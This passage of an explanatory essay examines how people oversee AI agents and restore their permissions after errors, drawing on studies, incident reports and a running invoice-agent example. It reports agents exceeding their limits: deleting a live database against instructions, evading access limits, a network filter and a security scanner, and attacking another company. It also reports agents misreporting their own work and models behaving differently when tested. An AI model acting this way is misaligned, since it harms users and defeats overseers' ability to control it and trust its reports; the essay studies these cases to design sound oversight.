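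Anthropic also reports that the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 of the commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't work, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

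If these results hold in ordinary work, an experienced user loses little when she stops approving each command. But neither of Anthropic's publications measures how many harmful actions users stop in time after they switch to watching, so the results don't show that watching works better.

People also appear to oversee complex tasks less than simple ones. On the service other companies use to build agents with Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

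On 14 August, Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Measurements of auto-approval after that date will partly reflect the new default, so they aren't directly comparable with the February trend. In auto mode, if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to ask the user for approval again.

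### What people do after a particular error

These figures don't show whether people use a system again after it makes an error. The clearest record of this comes from Asta, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed its logs from February to August 2025. Of first-time users whose first attempt succeeded, 53% came back, compared with 10% of those who encountered a "catastrophic" error.

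The 43-point difference is much larger than most effects in the trust experiments. It fits the earlier calculation, in which an error matters most when the system has no track record to offset it, and these users could easily search elsewhere. The errors may not explain the whole gap, since the people whose requests failed could have been less likely to return anyway. The comparison also doesn't show how people would respond to an error by an agent that had worked well for six weeks.

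Experience with the task seems to matter as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic calls these sessions abandoned, but some users may have returned to the task later.

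The measure of expertise may also exaggerate how much expertise helps people recover. A model rated each user partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students' departures were more closely linked to failed attempts to fix errors than to the number of errors. Students typically left when ChatGPT kept apologising without producing a correct answer. Those who adapted their questions after ChatGPT stated its limitations tended to stay, leaving at 3% of the rate otherwise expected (hazard ratio 0.03). An effect that large is suspect. The sample may have been too small, or students who stayed longer may have had more time to adapt their questions.

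Some people keep using an AI system after it fails seriously because it has helped them with other things. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that even consequential errors did not significantly change usage among participants who felt that AI had given them more control over their lives. One of them, Rhonda, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation. It repeatedly told her that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

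Her decision is understandable, though helping someone leave a cult is poor evidence that a chatbot can prepare slides. Her decision is also very different from that of a first-time Asta user, who has not yet received any help from it.

Developers who keep working with a coding agent after correcting it or objecting to its work often run into more problems. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one.

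If the errors were independent slips and all projects were equally difficult, those two rates would be the same. Hard projects probably explain part of the difference, but some errors also recurred. Among sessions with some kind of trouble, malformed commands and similar operating mistakes were about four times as common as usual in the session after one that contained them. A developer who starts a new session without finding the cause should therefore expect to see such a mistake again.

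Agents rarely correct their errors unprompted. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent corrected its work after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. Developers may have resolved many of the episodes that had no visible resolution by editing the code themselves, outside the conversation.

In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems fell. The damage was usually small, and only 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse. The projects belonged to developers who had made their logs public, so errors inside companies are largely missing from the data.

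### Incidents at five points in time

Those 11 episodes are too few for statistics on serious harm. Reports of single incidents give more detail, including what the people responsible did next.

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. In April 2026, an agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS.

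AI labs have published accounts of their own failures, including OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table compares the responses in five cases.

| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light | What the company restricted | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent deleted a live database against instructions | The user noticed | The agent's access to live data | Recovery of the data, and separate databases for development and live use |
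| OpenAI's long-running model, reported July 2026 | The model got round limits on its access | OpenAI was monitoring limited internal use | All internal use of the model | New tests, further training and a monitor, checked against earlier failures |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents in a security evaluation broke into another company | The company that was attacked disclosed it | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger controls, though OpenAI's exact test for resuming is unclear |
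| Anthropic's evaluations, reported July and August 2026 | Models in security tests acted on real systems without permission | Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and a government institute reported a further case | Security evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Automatic blocking, better isolation and rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | An agent got past a network filter | OpenAI reported it | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI requires confidence in additional safeguards |

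### Who noticed

Lemkin found out about the deletion himself, and the agent then told him he couldn't recover the data. He tried to restore it anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the database.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the evaluation scored answers.

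OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems, during evaluations that Anadolu Agency dates back to April. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its security work earlier in the year had focused on other systems, and the company says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

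OpenAI's long-running model is the table's clearest case of a developer finding a problem through its own monitoring. OpenAI had told the model to report a result only on an internal channel, but contributors to the public project it was working on were asked to post openly. The model spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions, then posted the result. On another task, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. The reasoning trace was useful here because the model had written in it that it was trying to get past the scanner.

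The incident was detected quickly, and OpenAI closed the public post soon afterwards. By then, other participants in the project had seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

### What was fixed before work resumed

OpenAI withdrew the long-running model from internal use, built tests from the observed failures, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be harmful even when each step seems harmless. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

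The company then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test is better evidence than a promise, but it would be more convincing with numbers. A model also doesn't always repeat the same action when someone replays a situation.

The severity ratings also look too lenient. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did no harm. If the invoice agent ordered a second £4,200 payment that failed because the bank's website was down, the manager would not want to record that as a minor error.

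After the tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since redeployment began several weeks earlier. OpenAI doesn't say how much the model had done in that time, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is. If the model had completed 300 independent tasks without a serious failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

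On the day it published that report, OpenAI also found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The report and the finding are consistent, since the report concerned internal use of a particular model and the finding concerned a security evaluation. But an overseer who restores access in one setting learns little about whether the safeguards in another are adequate.

Anthropic resumed different activities at different times. It resumed internal security evaluations with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. External evaluations resumed under new practices, including checking that the environment is sealed, stating what the model may do and monitoring each run as it happens. Most training restarted after several weeks, but some high-risk environments stayed closed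 until a person could review them, and others waited for a better classifier.

Evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Under one of the new practices, Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open.

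Anthropic resumed this work before it had finished investigating the cause. It suspected that the models had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. METR had already published its review of the OpenAI incident, while Anthropic was still planning one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Restarting can still be sensible if the new barriers would work whatever the cause turns out to be. For example, a manager who doesn't yet know why her agent made the same payment twice can let it prepare payments again, as long as a clerk releases them.

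The conditions also depend on people applying them properly. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitor's warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

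On 18 August, as part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, two days after METR's report. On 20 September, 23 days after that hold ended, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

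That suggests the earlier safeguards were incomplete. OpenAI may also have become better at noticing such failures, in which case a shorter gap between incidents would partly be a sign of improvement. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many agents ran and how closely OpenAI watched them before and after the change.

OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, attributes the pause to the incident on 20 September. The Associated Press connects the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites.

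OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to this pause by 7 October 2026. The company said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no public test for others to judge when it had met that condition. Its release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October doesn't show whether training has resumed, because the model could have written them before the pause.

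### Cases that nobody reports

These cases have no comparison group, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's evaluations would have gone wrong again without the new barriers, or whether OpenAI's two-week pause prevented anything.

Anthropic tested one possible cause in a controlled experiment by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated security tasks, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports repairing faulty environments, but it doesn't show how long a pause should last or when it can safely end.

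The companies also chose which incidents to describe and which facts to include. A user who loses a database may complain publicly, and a company that discovers a break-in may publish a warning. But when only the developer has noticed a problem, whether the public learns of it depends much more on the developer's willingness to report it. Published cases therefore can't show how often systems fail, or how often a repair is enough without a public announcement.

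A late report can also harm the people who needed to act on it. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Until then, the government could not use OpenAI's information to look for affected records or decide what access to close.

A company can send a provisional warning while it is still establishing what happened, and correct the warning later if it turns out to be wrong. If the invoice agent's vendor discovered the matching defect and waited 40 days to tell its customers, the manager's agent would process about 1,300 more invoices before she knew to check them.

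## Proposed rules for correcting errors and continuing

The companies in those incidents mostly decided how to resume only after something had gone wrong. An overseer who sets a rule beforehand doesn't have to invent one under the pressure of a loss or a deadline. The rule needs five parts: limits on the damage an error can do, a response that fits the error, protection for people who report errors promptly, a search for the cause, and restoration conditions, which state what someone has to show before the system gets its permissions back.

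### Limiting the damage beforehand

People can more easily keep working with a system whose errors can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes. An R0 action only reads information. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action it can repair the damage except for a small difference that its user accepts. Destructive changes inside a closed system are R3 by default. R4 includes any action the software doesn't recognise. It also includes anything disclosed to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The software asks a person before any R2, R3 or R4 action.

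An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the person restoring it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A draft payment meets all three requirements. A released payment fails the last two, because the supplier has the £4,200 and the company needs the supplier's help to get it back. At the same error rate, the manager can therefore be much more forgiving of an agent that prepares payments than of one that releases them.

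Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The software would have asked for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have required it in 18. In harmless runs, the software would have asked only 9 more times than under the simpler rule (1,904 against 1,895). But it caught the 11 additional harmful actions only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak, and the comparison leaves out another 18 successful attacks. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused approval.

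The classes are also hard to apply consistently. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of tools with an AI assistant's help, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the pair's draft. Most of the rest were stricter. An overseer would do better to write a list for the few actions her agent takes than to rely on a general register.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In the same study, restoring a file from a snapshot erased whatever a colleague had added since. If the manager restored yesterday's ledger to remove the duplicate, she would lose the record of today's legitimate payments. A checkpoint (a saved state an agent can return to) may also contain errors. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes a perfectly restored document that had already failed validation, and treats choosing where to resume as a separate decision. *AgentRewind*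 (2026) returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint but keeps information from the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

Few systems can reverse effects in the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 27 of 435 works offered any rollback, and that methods for undoing a completed payment or deletion were rarer still. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an error that is easier to prevent than to undo, in which an agent sends a payment, gets no reply from the bank, and sends it again. This could also explain the double payment. The agent should check with the bank whether the first payment went through before it retries. After a restore, an agent may also write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new, so the company should identify each payment by the debt it settles, not by the agent's request.

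Delaying a payment can give people time to cancel it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) quotes consultant CJ Combs, whose client's agent puts new records in a temporary buffer, where an employee can stop duplicates. The invoice agent could similarly hold payments until the end of the day, which would do little harm if few of them are urgent.

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is a person's approval. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in production. None of the 19 let an agent take high-risk actions without a person's involvement, but only 4 of the 25 had tested what they would do after an incident.

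Approval can easily become a formality, as it did for the professional testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and planting known errors to test whether the overseer still notices them. Real duplicates are too rare to use for this test, because at one in 1,400 invoices the manager would see only ten in about 14 months. If the company plants ten, blocks them from reaching the bank and finds that she catches them all, it can be 95% confident that she catches at least 74% of duplicates like those (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

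### Matching the response to the error

An overseer can reduce an agent's freedom without switching it off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator does the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and acts. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only watch or press an emergency switch. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so the overseer can lower an agent's level without making it less capable.

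The essay doesn't match levels to errors. For the invoice agent, a sensible match might be:

| What the manager finds | Response | Her role afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip | A second check on large payments | Approver for large payments |
| A systematic defect | Hold the affected suppliers' payments until a fix passes its tests | Operator for those suppliers, approver for the rest |
| An action outside its permitted scope | Remove the agent's technical ability to release payments | Approver for every payment |
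| Concealment or serious harm | Suspend the agent and compare its reports with bank statements | Operator, if she restores it at all |

She won't know at first which row applies, so the rule also needs a default. OpenAI adopted one after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Similarly, the manager would stop the agent from releasing payments as soon as the supplier calls, and decide on anything harsher once she knows more.

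Narrower permissions return work to people, who may have become worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve a system's work get less practice at the task and pay less attention, so they are least prepared when the system fails. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", and research on older automated systems supports it. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on programmers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither measures how many of an agent's errors people miss.

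Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because people using a search engine get something to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks and regular practice without AI. For example, a clerk who matches a few dozen invoices by hand each week can take over when the manager restricts the agent, and this practice costs little.

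Some errors should end a deployment. The clearest case is an agent that has concealed serious harm for a reason nobody can find, because any test of a repair would depend partly on the agent's good behaviour. An agent should also be withdrawn if its worst plausible error would do more harm than all its work does good, even if that error is rare. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on a decision of this kind. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. The company still hopes to train future models from the same base.

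### Protecting people who report errors

Early reports limit harm, but people hesitate to report their own mistakes to someone who can punish them. Since 1975, American aviation has addressed this by having pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA. NASA removes the names before it shares any findings with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to NASA, the programme's analysts are not allowed to have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

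The protection is limited. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.
- The person reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

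NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached, and the FAA remains free to act on evidence from other sources.

These limits largely meet the objection that people will exploit forgiveness. The FAA came to believe that an earlier version, which gave broader immunity, kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Under the current version, a pilot can't escape the penalty for a deliberate violation by reporting it, and she can't rely on the waiver again soon after using it. The programme has lasted five decades, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. This is good evidence that the arrangement can last, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

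Much of this could apply to the people around an AI system. The vendor's contract could waive the penalty for accidental defects that the vendor reports promptly, and keep it for defects that the vendor hides. A ten-day limit would let the invoice agent process about 330 more invoices, so one working day would be better.

Protecting the agent from punishment for reporting its errors makes sense mainly during training, as with OpenAI's confessions, because an agent that starts every session without memory of earlier ones can't be deterred by past punishment. But if the manager suspended the agent after every error it reported, and the vendor trained later versions to avoid suspension, those versions could learn to report fewer errors.

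Software companies use blameless reviews for a similar purpose. After a failure, the people involved write down what happened, what each of them knew at the time and which safeguards failed, then assign each repair an owner and a deadline. The reviewers assume that their colleagues acted reasonably on the information they had, because an engineer who expects blame will leave things out. People reviewing the double payment would ask why the payment system accepted two payments for one delivery, rather than which clerk should have noticed. They should assume good faith from the people involved, but not from an agent that may have misreported its work.

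### Finding and fixing the cause

A review depends on records that the agent can't rewrite. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But 11 of the 25 leaders in the survey that Faye describes admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across several systems. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, which would show if the agent had reported "no exceptions" on a day when it found one.

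Once the overseer knows the cause, she can ask for a repair that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents are suited to coordinating work, but an ordinary script should carry out critical steps. A script does the same thing every time, records each change and can save instructions for reversing it. For example, a script that blocks a second payment against the same delivery note would have stopped the £4,200 payment whether the agent had misread a digit, confused two invoice numbers or retried after a lost reply.

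The repair can also fail, so the overseer needs a way to undo it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends having a procedure for returning to the previous version and testing it in advance. Restoring an old prompt may not be enough if the new version has changed the agent's memory, its tools or records in other systems.

### What it takes to restore permissions

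The simplest restoration condition is a run of work without errors. If a system errs on a share *x* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that *n* of them in a row will be correct is (1 − *x*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *x*, the overseer needs a run so long that a system with that rate would complete it at most 5% of the time:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *x*)

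| Error rate to rule out | Correct tasks needed in a row | Time at the invoice agent's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | About 9 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 90 days |

This test is strict enough that a system that errs on only 0.1% of tasks still has a 26% chance of making an error in the 299 tasks and failing. The overseer can instead allow one error in 473 tasks, which gives the same confidence about the 1% rate, but she has to choose this version before she starts. She also has to count every attempt, because a system with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-task test on a single attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

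For the invoice agent, a more basic problem is that the test is too short to show improvement. The agent had made one known error in about 1,400 invoices, and at that rate it would still get 299 in a row right 81% of the time. Showing an improvement would take nearly 4,200 correct invoices in a row, or about 18 weeks of work.

A better test repeats the conditions that caused the error. The manager could give the agent 59 pairs of invoices that bill the same debt under two different numbers. If it handles them all correctly, she can be 95% confident that it would pay fewer than 5% of such pairs twice. If one real invoice in 1,400 has a second copy like this, that means less than one double payment per 28,000 invoices. The pairs have to vary as real ones do, because testing 59 pairs from one supplier with one layout is close to repeating a single test 59 times.

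The arithmetic fails if the system behaves differently when it is tested. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the test tasks as tests and always behaves well on those. Then only about 30 of 299 correct results are evidence of how it does ordinary work, and 30 correct results only rule out error rates above about 9.5%. A longer test doesn't remove this kind of bias. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reports simulations in which a naive rule chose updates using an overly optimistic evaluator. At the highest level of optimism, the rule adopted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 trials, both with samples of 5,000 and with samples of 80,000.

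Overseers can reduce this problem by testing the agent on real work that it has no reason to think is a test, and having a person check each result before it takes effect. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also tells developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set a level at which they stop.

Test results also stop applying when the work or the agent changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, though a minor update could get a quicker review. This is only a proposal, but the manager can apply the same principle by requiring new tests when the agent is updated or starts handling invoices in foreign currencies.

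After restoration, she needs to know how many more errors to accept. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is the remaining 0.1%. Developers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once they use it up, they release only repairs until the service meets its target again.

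The invoice agent handles about 1,000 invoices a month, so the same target would allow one wrong payment a month. After a second, a clerk would take charge of releasing payments again. An agent that errs on 0.05% of invoices would exceed this limit in about 9% of months, while one that errs on 1% would exceed it almost every month.

A vendor that knows the budget may leave small faults unfixed while the total stays within it, which is the usual weakness of a generous strategy. The manager can set a second limit in pounds and allow no budget for concealment. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent, they should share one budget because they share any defect. With separate budgets, the same error could happen 50 times before any copy exceeded its budget.

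### The invoice agent, from error to restoration

On the morning the supplier's bookkeeper calls, the manager withdraws the agent's permission to release payments but lets it keep preparing them. She asks the bank whether both payments went out and asks the supplier to return one. She saves the logs before anyone changes the software and reports the error to the vendor the same day. The vendor warns its other customers, whose agents may have the same defect.

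She then reruns the batch 30 times on a copy of the accounts, and the agent pays twice every time. Its trace contains the line treating "0412" and "412" as different invoices. A fixed search of the past 1,400 payments, by supplier, amount and delivery note, finds two smaller duplicates that nobody had reported. The agent has therefore made three errors in 1,400 payments, and the manager needs to call two more suppliers.

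The vendor corrects the matching rule, and the company adds the script that blocks a second payment for the same delivery. The agent then handles all 59 test pairs correctly. For the next 299 ordinary invoices, it prepares payments and a clerk checks each one before releasing it. This stage would probably reveal whether the repair had broken something else, but it can't show that the duplicates have stopped. After about nine days, the manager lets the agent release domestic payments below £500, and a month later lets it release larger ones, within the error budget. The clerk continues to handle payments in foreign currencies until the agent has passed a separate test on them.

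Suppose instead that the logs show the agent finding the duplicate and then reporting "no exceptions". The manager suspends it and checks all six weeks of payments against bank statements. The 59 pairs would still test its matching, but they can't test whether it reports honestly. If she uses the agent again, it should only prepare payments, because a clerk with the original documents can then check the work without relying on the agent's reports.

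### Safety cases and outside evaluators

AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether to continue training a model that has misbehaved. One proposal is to use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries with dangerous equipment already use safety cases.

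On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines apply to this stage of training, not to deployment, and cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

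OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal to public use. OpenAI reviews its own models, and its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may also examine the decisions.

OpenAI's restart after the network-filter incident of 20 September shows how much difference an outside check could make. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Testing the barrier that had failed was a sensible condition for restarting. But OpenAI decided itself that it had met this condition, and didn't announce the restart until 23 October.

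The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

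Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, could do that checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. Both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see, publish and stop.

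An evaluator's most important power is to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American proposal for compulsory pre-release evaluations by a government centre. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the centre were understaffed, its evaluations would be a formality.

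### Promises, laws and competition

Competition weakens any promise to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in effect since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals, but the policy then offers the least protection when competitors are closest.

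Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Zvi suggests that Anthropic hold back its next top model until the end of 2026 unless OpenAI releases an upgrade or another company catches up. A conditional pause like this hurts the company less than pausing alone, but it works only if each company can see what the others are doing, which is another reason for outside evaluators.

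Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It treats granting an AI irrevocable high-stakes power as a much more serious step. The constitution doesn't give a measurable condition for restoring autonomy, such as a number of tasks or a test that an outsider could apply.

The rules below differ in who can enforce them.

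| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law in force | Developers track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or later | Effective human oversight, including the ability to override the system |
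| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary commitment | Safeguards before a highly capable model is deployed, and during development at the "Critical" level |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Voluntary commitment | Published safety roadmaps and risk reports, without the earlier pledge to pause |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary commitment by Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing access for outsiders |
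| National rules in the United States | Proposal | Testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. A company can change its voluntary commitments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company's leaders can reject its safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for binding rules.

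Reporting laws also depend on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of one. California's law defines its own term, but it concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so no developer would have to report a £4,200 double payment under it. For ordinary errors, the manager's protection depends mostly on her contract with the vendor. The contract should say how soon the vendor must report a defect, who may inspect the logs and which tests the agent must pass before it can release payments again.
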